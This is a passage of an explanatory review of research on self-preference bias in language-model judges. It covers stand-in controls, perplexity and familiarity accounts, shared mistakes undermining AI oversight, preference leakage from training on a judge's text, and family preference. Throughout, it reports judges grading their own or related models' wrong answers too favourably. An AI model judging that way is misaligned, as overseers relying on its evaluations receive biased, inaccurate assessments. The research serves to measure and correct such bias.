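A bias of zero can be just as misleading. If a judge gives itself 0.7 on every question, regardless of the answers, and wins 70% of the time, its bias is 0.21 − 0.21 = 0. The votes it gives its bad answers cancel out the votes it withholds from its good ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore study U by itself, which corresponds to the rate of unearned votes that Chen and colleagues had measured. But U can't distinguish random guessing from favouritism either, so they needed a control.

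### Putting another model's losing answer in its place

The control works question by question. Suppose the judge's answer loses to a rival's according to the gold label. The experimenter looks for other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that rival's. The judge then compares one of these stand-in answers with the rival's, just as it compared its own. The question is just as hard, but the judge wrote neither answer.

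For example, a judge might give its own losing answer 0.50 against the rival. If it gives two stand-in answers 0.48 and 0.42, their average is 0.45, and the surplus for its own answer is 0.05. Roytburg and colleagues calculate this surplus for every question the judge lost, with each pair shown in both orders, and test whether the average surplus is above zero. A positive average means the judge gives its own failures more credit than it gives other models' failures.

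In the latest version of their paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Roytburg and colleagues apply the control to four earlier studies: Chen and colleagues' work on checkable answers, the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension experiment, and *Beyond the Surface*, by a different Chen and colleagues. Together these cover 16 models and nine datasets. Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues report that an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference disappeared, and that about half of the findings remained statistically significant.

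The table shows some of their results as percentages of the vote. The middle column is the first column minus the surplus. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, and QuALITY is a reading-comprehension test.

| Judge and task | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for other models' losing answers | Surplus for own | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
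| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 873 |
| Llama 4 Scout, QuALITY | 35.3 | 28.8 | 6.5 | 2,146 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |

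(The running text of the paper sometimes disagrees with its own results table. For Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, the text has the vote falling from 49% to 3.2%, while the table has 39.1% and 6.8%. The figures here follow the table.)

The control gave opposite results for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU and GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail. Both judges gave their own losing answers about half the vote or more. Llama 3.3 gave other models' wrong answers a much smaller share, so a surplus of 23.3 points remains. GPT-4 gave other models' losing summaries a larger share than it gave its own, so its apparent self-preference became negative.

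### What the 89.6% means

The headline figure can make a serious bias look small. It measures the drop from U, which counts every vote for a losing answer as self-preference, including random guesses. Suppose a judge voted for its own losing answers 75% of the time and for other models' losing answers 50% of the time. The figure would show a two-thirds reduction in self-preference, even though the remaining bias would be serious. Llama 3.3's result on MMLU counts as a 64% reduction, but the remaining surplus of 23.3 points would matter in almost any use of a judge.

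The average also includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when the surplus is negative. The 89.6% matches a simple average over the 50 results outside the news summaries, and capping each reduction at 100% lowers it to about 85%. The comparison is clearer in percentage points. Across those 50 results, judges on average gave 38.8% of the vote to their own losing answers and 34.0% to other models' losing answers. So the typical judge's main problem was that it was bad at these questions, though it also leaned slightly towards itself.

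Of the 54 results in the table, 28 show a significant surplus and 21 show no surplus or a negative one. If no judge had any bias, a 5% threshold would produce about three significant results by chance, so 28 is good evidence that some bias remains. But a result can miss significance just because there is little data. Qwen2.5 7B had a surplus of 9.4 points on MATH500 and narrowly missed the threshold with 29 losing answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a surplus of only 3.1 points in translation but passed because it had 690 losing answers.

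Some of the samples are very noisy. For example, Gemma 2 27B's surplus of 1.4 points on MATH500 combines a surplus of 23.6 against one rival with a deficit of 36.1 against another. On datasets with several rivals, the same question can also be counted more than once. The significance test treats these repeated entries as independent, which probably makes some results look more certain than they are.

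### Larger judges still favour themselves

The control changes which models look biased. On AlpacaEval, the raw rate falls as Qwen2.5 models get larger, from 49.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 22.3% at 32 billion, but the surplus rises. It is about zero for the smallest model, 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Someone choosing a judge by the raw rate would therefore choose the model with the largest surplus. The smallest model's raw rate was high because it gave half its vote to losing answers, whoever wrote them.

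Qwen2.5 72B shows a similar pattern on code. Its raw rate of 25.8% was among the lowest of the eleven judges, but its surplus of 10.3 points was the highest. On MMLU, the surplus rises with each larger Qwen2.5 model, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Roytburg and colleagues agree that the link between size and self-preference found in earlier work remains after their control, and say that their results complement those findings.

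This counts against the simplest version of the second view. If self-preference were only a by-product of being unsure, it should fade as judges improve, and the surplus should be near zero for all of them. Instead, the weak judges are the ones whose self-preference disappears. Nearly all the judges here predate 2025, and the newest, Llama 4 Scout, is from that year, so these results don't show how large the surplus is in the models people use now. But they give no reason to expect that better models will have less of it.

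### Reasoning before the verdict, with a control

The control also makes the benefit of reasoning less clear. Asking a judge to reason may help it reject wrong answers in general without reducing any bias toward its own. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with five of the same judges on the three tasks with checkable answers and found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces the surplus.

When the judges reasoned, Qwen2.5 14B went from a deficit of 2.8 points to a surplus of 18.4 in mathematics, and Qwen2.5 7B's surplus rose from 9.4 to 18.9. On MMLU, the raw rate rose for four of the five judges when they reasoned, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that it fell for all of them.

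The detailed results show more benefit from reasoning than this summary suggests. On MMLU, the surplus fell for all five judges, and Llama 3.3 70B's dropped from 23.3 points to 9.7. In code, it fell for four of the five. The average over the 15 combinations of judge and task fell from 6.6 points to 4.4. This improvement is modest, and it is not very certain because the number of losing answers differs a lot between the two sets of results (29 against 148 for Qwen2.5 7B in mathematics). Seven of the 15 combinations still had a significant surplus after reasoning.

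### How well the control works

The control's main weakness is that it matches answers on whether they lost, but not on how badly. One losing answer might fall just short of the rival's while another is nonsense, and a sensible judge would give the first more credit. The control will therefore hide real self-preference if the stand-in answers are better than the judge's own, and create a false appearance of it if they are worse.

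This probably affects the GPT-4 result. Its stand-ins were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all large models from 2024, whereas GPT-4 dates from 2023. Their losing summaries may well have been better than GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave the stand-ins' summaries 67% of the vote against texts that the gold label rated better. The result undermines the claim that GPT-4 favoured its own bad summaries, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself, and it could hide a moderate self-preference. It also rests on only 59 summaries. GPT-3.5 had a similar deficit of 22.2 points on the same collection, with smaller stand-ins and 114 summaries.

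Roytburg and colleagues checked whether the stand-ins were generally too strong or too weak by comparing each judge's win rate with the average win rate of its stand-ins. The correlation was 0.85, and the two rates were usually close to equal. This makes a large overall mismatch unlikely, but it is weak evidence about any particular pair of answers. A judge that prefers models from its own developer might also favour stand-ins from that developer, which would shrink its surplus, so they repeated the analysis without those stand-ins. The results barely changed.

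A second mismatch works in the opposite direction. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, the judge wrongly answered C, and the stand-in wrongly answered D. The judge still rates C as correct, so it prefers its own answer to the rival's A. When it compares the stand-in's D with the rival's A, it rates both as wrong and splits its vote. The control therefore records a large surplus for the judge's own answer, although the judge would have given the same credit to C from any source. This consistency doesn't require the judge to recognize its own answer.

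To deal with this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that had made the same mistake as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks with checkable answers, three judges still had a surplus: Llama 3.3 70B (13.5 points), Qwen2.5 32B (11.8) and Qwen2.5 72B (7.9). The other eight had none. This is the best evidence in the paper that some judges favour their own answers for reasons beyond agreeing with them. However, the size of the surplus depends on how the stand-ins are chosen. When they were instead the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, Llama 3.3's surplus was only 2.1 points.

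On open-ended tasks, the gold labels are open to doubt. For AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, Roytburg and colleagues reused the labels from *Beyond the Surface*, which are majority votes by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For the news summaries, they used GPT-5, with a prompt they first checked against a small set of human verdicts. None of these models was judging its own text, so the labels should not contain self-preference. But the three labelling models behind the majority votes agreed only moderately, with Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.68, and they may share preferences that people don't.

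Wrong labels inflate U. If a judge's answer is labeled the loser when it was better, the judge's correct vote for it counts as unearned. The same errors affect the stand-in answers, so subtracting the two votes removes part of the problem, but not all of it if the labels are wrong more often about one model's style than another's. Roytburg and colleagues recommend human labels for future work. For now, the results on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions deserve more trust than those on open-ended tasks, even though their samples are smaller.

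### Are the judges really unsure?

The control shows that judges give other models' wrong answers a lot of credit, but not whether they are guessing or are confident and mistaken. Roytburg and colleagues tried to measure this with entropy, which for a choice between two texts is 1 when the judge is split evenly and 0 when it is certain. On questions that a judge had failed, they compared its average entropy when judging its own answer with its average when judging a stand-in's, and found a correlation of 0.85. They take this as a sign that the judge's uncertainty comes from the question and has little to do with whose answer it is reading.

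However, entropy ignores which text the judge prefers. A judge that assigns its own answer a probability of 0.8 has the same entropy, about 0.72 bits, as one that assigns it 0.2. Entropy therefore can't show whether a judge strongly favours its own wrong answers. The correlation fits with hard questions making judges unsure, but it would also fit with considerable favouritism.

Some judges are clearly not guessing. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers on MMLU 95.7% of the vote against Llama 3.2 1B and 87.1% against Mistral 7B. Against Llama 3.2 1B, it gave other models' wrong answers nearly as much (about 89%), so most of its confidence there seems to come from a mistaken belief about the question. Against Mistral 7B, it gave other models' wrong answers about 70%, which leaves 17 points that such a belief doesn't explain.

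Roytburg and colleagues do not claim to know what causes such a surplus. For MMLU, they suggest that training may have led models to prefer certain ways of arguing, which then appear in their own answers. Even when a stand-in reaches the same wrong conclusion as the judge, its answer is worded differently. A surplus under this control could therefore come from the judge recognising its own answer, or from it preferring the answer's wording without recognising who wrote it.

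## The third view: judges favour what is familiar, whoever wrote it

On the third view, a judge favours text that resembles what it would have written, and its own text usually resembles that most closely. On this view, it would favour an equally familiar text by another author just as much.

A text can be familiar in its wording, which perplexity measures, or in its conclusions, including wrong ones. Researchers have mostly studied these separately.

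### Predictable wording

The perplexity account comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two models, and had eight of the site's models judge the pairs. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six small open models of the same period, all now outdated.

They measured bias by comparing how often a judge agreed with people when people preferred its response and when they preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where people preferred its response (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 cases where they preferred the other (42.5%). The difference, 0.52, was the largest of the eight. Much of it could arise without partiality. By Roytburg and colleagues' reasoning, if GPT-4 had simply guessed whenever its own response was worse, it would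 have agreed with people in 50% of those cases and still scored about 0.45.

Some of GPT-4's choices look like a matter of taste. One user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. Neither response contained an error. The human judge and GPT-3.5 both chose the plain list, and GPT-4 chose its own.

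Wataoka and colleagues suggest that such preferences come from training, which lowers a model's perplexity on the text it learns from. On this account, high-perplexity text is of a kind that was rare in the model's training data and that the model may not understand well.

To test this, they calculated each judge's perplexity for both responses in a pair, grouped the pairs by the difference, and counted how often the judge chose the first response in each group. They did the same for people's choices. The human comparison matters because predictable text may also be better text, in which case people should favour it too. Four of the six open models (Koala, two sizes of Vicuna, and a model from the Open Assistant project) favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did, as did later models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 lines.

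### Separating familiarity from authorship

This shows only that judges prefer predictable text. They might also favour their own text by more than its predictability explains. To test this, Wataoka and colleagues separated the pairs that included the judge's own response from those that didn't, and compared the two groups at the same difference in perplexity. If authorship matters, a judge should choose the more predictable response more often when it wrote that response itself, whereas the rate should be the same in both groups if only familiarity matters.

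For the same four models, the two groups looked alike. Each of the six models also had lower average perplexity for its own responses than for other models'. Together, these results would explain self-preference even if authorship had no effect on the judgments.

However, the test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with by far the strongest bias, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for it. Of the four judges that fit the account, only Vicuna 13B and Koala had shown much self-preference. Vicuna 7B's was close to zero, and the Open Assistant model slightly undervalued its own responses.

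The result is also compatible with a version of the recognition view. A model might identify its own text by how predictable it is. It would then mistake another author's equally predictable text for its own, and favour it for that reason. Matching texts on perplexity can show that the true author makes no difference, but a judge's mistaken belief about the author could still matter, and Wataoka and colleagues didn't ask their judges who wrote each text.

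Pombal and colleagues ran a similar test on nine newer open models and found less support for the familiarity explanation. For each model, they divided all the outputs it had judged into quarters by its perplexity on them. If perplexity explained self-preference, a judge should treat its own failures and unrelated models' failures alike within a quarter. In the most predictable quarter, judges still wrongly passed their own failing code 1.48 times as often as unrelated models' failing code. On medical conversations the ratio was only 1.03. Few of a judge's own outputs fell in the other quarters, so we can learn little from them. Each quarter also covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own code may be the most predictable in its quarter. Familiarity could therefore explain some of the 1.48 ratio, but probably not all of it.

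Chae and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that familiarity was not a substantial driver in their setting. Judges gave higher scores to their own selections, but the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. They also point out that familiarity can't explain the effect of authorship labels, which change a score while the text stays the same.

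### Shared mistakes

An answer can also be familiar to a judge because the judge would have given the same one. A judge that grades by answering the question again will pass any wrong answer that matches its own mistake, whether that answer came from the judge, a related model or an unrelated source.

Suppose a judge answers 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly and another model answers 60% correctly. The judge passes the other model's answer if it matches its own and fails it otherwise. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 42% of the questions. Both are wrong on another 12%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those, which adds 4%. The judge therefore gives the other model a score of 46%, well below its true accuracy of 60%.

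Now suppose the mistakes overlap as much as possible. The judge correctly answers every question that the other model gets right, and whenever the judge is wrong, the other model gives the same wrong answer. They agree on 60% + 30% = 90% of the questions, so the judge gives the other model a score of 90%, nearly double its previous score, even though the other model is no more accurate than before.

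Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding up the products, and averaging over the questions. Chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. In the example it is 0.46, so complete overlap gives (0.90 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.81, while unrelated mistakes give 0. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing, whereas an older measure called error consistency wrongly counts them as agreeing.

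The experiment used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The experiment used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's similarity to each judge and its true accuracy.

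Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Both pass rates were far too high, and Llama 3.1 70B had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%. The pattern also held for models from different families.

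The correlation of 0.84 overstates the effect, because good models resemble good judges partly in that both are often right. With accuracy held constant, the correlation for each judge ranged from 0.35 (Llama 3.3 70B) to 0.65 (three smaller models). Squaring these figures suggests similarity accounts for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. Multiple-choice accuracy is also only a stand-in for accuracy in free text, so some real differences in quality may remain. Goel and colleagues say they have not established that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse.

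Models from different developers share mistakes too. Goel and colleagues compared 130 open models with others of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. Those models are at least a year and a half old, but Pombal and colleagues found overlap among newer judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked at requirements that all twelve models in their study had failed to meet, so the only correct verdict was "failed". Five judges from different families agreed more than they would by chance on which ones to pass, with a Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.15 for code and 0.31 for instructions. The figure for instructions is based on only 60 items.

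### Training on the judge's text

A developer can also make a model's writing familiar to a judge by training the model on text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Li et al. use that term for a judge's bias towards a student model trained on data from a model related to the judge.

They distinguish three relations between the data's author and the judge:

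- **Same model:** one model both writes the data and judges the student.
- **Inheritance:** the author or the judge was developed from the other, either by further training or by learning from its output.
- **Same family:** the two belong to one model line and probably share much of their design and original training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li et al. then trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. These students started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so that they would not carry over habits from other models. The three teachers then compared the students' answers to two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

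The preference leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same two students. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but only 40% of the time when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate under its own teacher is 20% above average (10 points out of 50). If there are no ties, the same holds for Gemini's student. The score is the mean of these two percentages, here 20%. Both judges see the same texts, so a difference in quality between the students doesn't by itself produce a positive score. But we can't tell from the score which judge is wrong, or whether they just have different reasonable tastes.

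With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. All the large effects involve Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama write similarly enough that the other's student is as familiar to each as its own. That would fit the third view well, but Li et al. did not test it.

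They examined the other relations with GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students only:

| Relation between data author and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

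In the inheritance test, the first student wrote answers, a new copy of Mistral learned from them, and the original teacher judged the new copy. The bias passed through the first student almost undiminished, even when the second round of training used different prompts.

For the family comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the data, but related models judged it. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same series, showed a moderate bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, from earlier series, showed little. The bias may be smaller because these models are more distantly related, but they are also weaker, and a judge that chooses erratically will show less bias of any kind. Every row uses the same pair of teachers and one small student model, so the ordering is more useful than the exact figures.

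The score was 23.6% when students imitated the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when they learned from the teacher's verdicts on pairs of other answers. Imitating a judge's answers therefore seems to pass on much more of the judge's preferences than learning from its verdicts does. The bias also grew with the share of teacher-written text in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

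### Favoured but not recognised

The recognition view could account for these results if judges mistook their students' text for their own, or recognised the student as a relative. Li et al. asked the judges to identify their students' responses. In pairs, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. None did better than about 53% with a single response either. Yet a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. So the students' texts carried clear marks of their teachers, and the teachers favoured those marks without being able to identify the students when asked. (Llama's 29.8% is so far below half that it must have been responding to something in the texts, even if it drew the wrong conclusion.)

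To find out which marks mattered, Li et al. had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the responses while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing stylistic features cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the score started at 18.8% and stayed above 14% after each change. Style and formatting therefore explain part of the bias, though the rewriting may also have changed the quality of the responses.

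Another of their tests used pairs of responses with human verdicts, where one response came from a model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on text from GPT-4 or a close relative. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's response more often than it wrongly chose the other, by 17.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing the responses didn't reduce the gap this time, and it was 18.7 points afterwards. Either the paraphrases kept the features that influenced GPT-4, or GPT-4 was responding to something deeper than wording.

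### Family preference with no self in the panel

If judges favour familiar text, they should prefer text from their own model family even when no judge sees its own text. *Who Judges Matters* tests this with four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The study is from 2026, but the models are from 2024. In its fully crossed design, one judge from each family compares every pair of families on every prompt, in both orders. With 194 prompts, six pairs, two orders and four judges, there are 9,312 judgments.

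A judge's preference for its own family's responses over everyone else's mostly tracks the quality of those responses, so it is hard to read as family preference. Across the four families, its correlation with the strength of their responses was 0.95. Qwen looks strongly biased by this measure (0.160) and Yi not at all (−0.004), but Qwen's responses were the best in the panel and Yi's the worst.

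The better comparison holds the responses fixed and changes the judge, to test whether Qwen's responses get more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three.

| Responses from | Support from own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

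(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) All four families benefited, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Yi's judge gave Yi's responses slightly less than half the vote overall, so a judge can favour its family and still rank it low.

The average is probably diluted, because swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs, and those pairs counted as ties. Among pairs with a consistent verdict the difference was 0.211, but these were a selected group in which the steadier judges carried more weight. The average also depends a good deal on one judge, Qwen, and falls to 0.037 without it.

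Quality doesn't seem to explain the family effect. On pairs where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to the statistical model left the effect about the same size. However, the annotators often disagreed, so they could have missed finer differences in quality.

Familiarity is a better explanation. Judges gave the tokens in their own family's responses an average log-probability of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other responses, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 against about 4. When the statistical model included this difference in likelihood, its family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. These coefficients are log-odds, so being from the judge's family raised a response's odds of support by about 35% before the adjustment and 12% after.

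The remaining 12% was still statistically significant. It could be a family preference that has nothing to do with predictability, or familiarity that the study missed because it measured likelihood only over the first 400 characters of each response. The 61% also doesn't show how much of the bias familiarity causes. A judge might find a response predictable because it is clear and well organised, and reward it for being clear. *Who Judges Matters* therefore treats the figure as descriptive and suggests that the proper test is to change a text's predictability while holding its quality fixed.

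Newer models also show family preference, sometimes strongly. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed failing code from its open relative GPT-oss-120B 11.9 times as often as failing code from other developers' models. GPT-oss-120B was 9.0 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failing code as other developers', compared with 6.0 times for its own. Some of this must come from ability, because strong models' failures are harder to spot. The family ratios for the two Claude 4.5 models were 1.6 and 1.7, close to the ratios for their own code.

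These ratios vary with the task. When the same models checked simple instructions, such as "no commas", most family ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2. On medical conversations, both Llama 4 judges were harder on their family than on other models (0.78 and 0.72). Family preference is therefore common, but a judge that shows it on one task may not show it on another.

### Model text against human text

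A finding about summaries seems to count against the third view. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so one might expect text that resembles it to be familiar to them. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had nine judges, with between about 1 and 12 billion parameters, compare summaries by people with summaries by models. The less a model's summary overlapped with the human one, the more often judges preferred the model's. This held for every judge except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, regardless of whether a judge tended to favour the first or the last summary in the prompt.

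Fang and colleagues measured overlap by counting shared words and short phrases. They used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for summaries of about 100, so length should not have mattered much. Few model summaries overlapped much with the human ones, so they also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping long phrases intact.

The result rules out a simple version of the third view, in which judges favour whatever resembles the human text they learned from. But Fang and colleagues measured word overlap, not perplexity, so they can't show whether judges favour text they find predictable. A model tends to write with words it finds likely, and people often don't, so a summary that looks less human may well be more predictable to a judge.

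The trend may also be less informative than it seems. A judge's preference, whatever its cause, should weaken as the two summaries become more alike. Consistent with this, more verdicts changed with the order in which the summaries were shown as overlap rose. There was also no gold label for quality, so the judges may sometimes have preferred the model's summary because it was better.

The judges' preferences between summaries bear more directly on the third view. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B showed similar preferences for summaries by Gemma 3 1B, although only Gemma 3 12B belongs to the same family. Fang and colleagues suggest that models may share a recognisable style despite their different training. If so, a judge's preference for its own family is a stronger form of a general preference for model-written text.

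### What should happen if familiarity is the cause

On this view, hiding the author's name should do little to reduce the bias, since the features that make a text familiar remain. Most of the experiments above withheld names and still found the bias, but that result is also consistent with the recognition view. The two views make different predictions when a judge is correctly told that a familiar text is someone else's. The judge should stop favouring the text if its bias comes from recognising its own writing, but should keep favouring it if the bias comes from familiarity.

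Models related to the judge should also benefit, in proportion to how predictable their text is to the judge and how many of its mistakes they share. A successor trained on its predecessor's writing should do particularly well when the predecessor is the judge, even if the predecessor can't identify it. None of these experiments tested whether that advantage remains when the predecessor judges the successor's values.

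The wording and shared-mistakes accounts also call for different remedies. Giving the judge a correct reference answer should stop it from approving mistakes it would have made itself, because it no longer has to work out the answer. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 reference answers to mathematics questions, it accepted far fewer wrong answers. But a reference answer should do much less to reduce a preference between two correct answers that differ only in wording.

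## How much self-preference is left when quality is held constant

If a judge favours its own text only because that text is better, or because it can't tell which text is better, the preference should disappear once an experimenter controls for both. If recognition or familiarity drives the preference, some of it should remain. Roytburg and colleagues used other models' losing answers as a control and still found significant self-preference in about half of their results. Other researchers have held quality constant in different ways, and the results depend nearly as much on the method as on the judge.

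### Subtracting an outside verdict

One correction is to have unrelated models judge the same pairs and subtract their verdict from the judge's. Chen and colleagues do this in *Beyond the Surface* (a different Chen led the work on mathematics and code). They assume that the probability of a judge picking its own answer is

σ(δ + b),

where δ is the quality gap between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge has b = 0, so the bias score is the average over all questions of

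σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

In practice, self-preference with quality held constant is measured as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of three unrelated models gives the same answers.

The score depends on the quality of the competing answer as well as on the bias. Suppose the bias b is 0.4. If the two answers are equally good, the judge picks its own 60% of the time instead of 50%, so the score is 10 points. If the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 2), the judge picks it 91.7% of the time instead of 88.1%, so the same bias gives a score of only 3.6 points.

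Qwen2.5 72B's results show why the panel's preference rate needs to be subtracted. On AlpacaEval, Qwen preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time. Qwen therefore underrated its own answers by 2.2 points, even though it chose them more than half the time. Llama preferred its own answers in 50% of the same pairs, while the panel preferred them in 45.5%, so Llama's self-preference score is 4.5 points.

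Other capable judges also had small scores. Qwen2.5 32B scored 2.6 points against Llama 3.1 70B, and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on the same base scored 4.8. QwQ 32B, another reasoning model from that base, scored only 0.6. However, its score could not have exceeded 7.6, because the panel already gave its answers 92.4% of the wins.

This method still counts guessing as bias. Chen and colleagues report 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. That model's self-preference disappeared under the losing-answer control, so its score mostly reflects an inability to judge.

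The method also depends on a neutral panel. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel preferred the larger model's answer in 66% of pairs and the annotators did in 63%, but they agreed on only 74 pairs (Cohen's kappa of about 0.43). The method uses only the overall win rate, where these disagreements mostly cancelled out. Still, a three-point error in that rate would be as large as most of the scores for capable judges.

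Chen and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in one style. With an "attractive" style, the score of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. With a humorous style, the score of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The familiarity view predicts these drops, but a good rewriter may also bring the two answers closer in quality. If the panel's win rate for the weaker model rose from 30% to 42%, the score of a judge that guessed at random would fall from 20 to 8.

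### Regression on human ratings

*Play Favorites* uses people instead of a panel of models. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers, and then rated all of them on six dimensions, such as helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained annotators rated each answer on the same dimensions. The analysis then fits this equation to the ratings:

judge's rating = leniency + β × human rating + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + adjustment for the dimension + error.

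β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ measures its self-preference, and λ measures its family preference. In a simulated example with β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and no other adjustments, a judge scores an answer that people rate 0.5 at 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. A judge that is generous to every model gets a high leniency term and no self-preference, whereas subtracting the human ratings from its ratings would make it look biased.

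GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias. Llama 3 8B judged its own answers more harshly than others', mainly when rating faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

These effects are small. Average ratings were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-preference was about 0.02. But when every model scores that high, 0.02 can change which of two models ranks higher.

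This method depends on how well the human ratings capture quality. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. Noisy ratings make a regression underestimate β, and γ can then include some of the effect of quality. Strong models would then seem to favour their own text, and weak models to underrate theirs, even if every judge were impartial.

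The results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern closely. GPT-3.5 doesn't, since it was one of the older models in the group and still favoured itself. *Play Favorites* also reports that the estimates stayed similar when ratings by models from outside the judge's family replaced the human ratings. The estimates shrank slightly without the two weakest models' answers, but remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So there is probably some real bias, though its exact size is doubtful.

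The equation also assumes that judges and people rate text the same way apart from self-preference and family preference. If a judge rates bulleted lists higher than people do, and also writes many of them, its preference for lists counts as self-preference. On the familiarity view this is correct, because self-preference consists of such preferences.

### Pairs built to be equal

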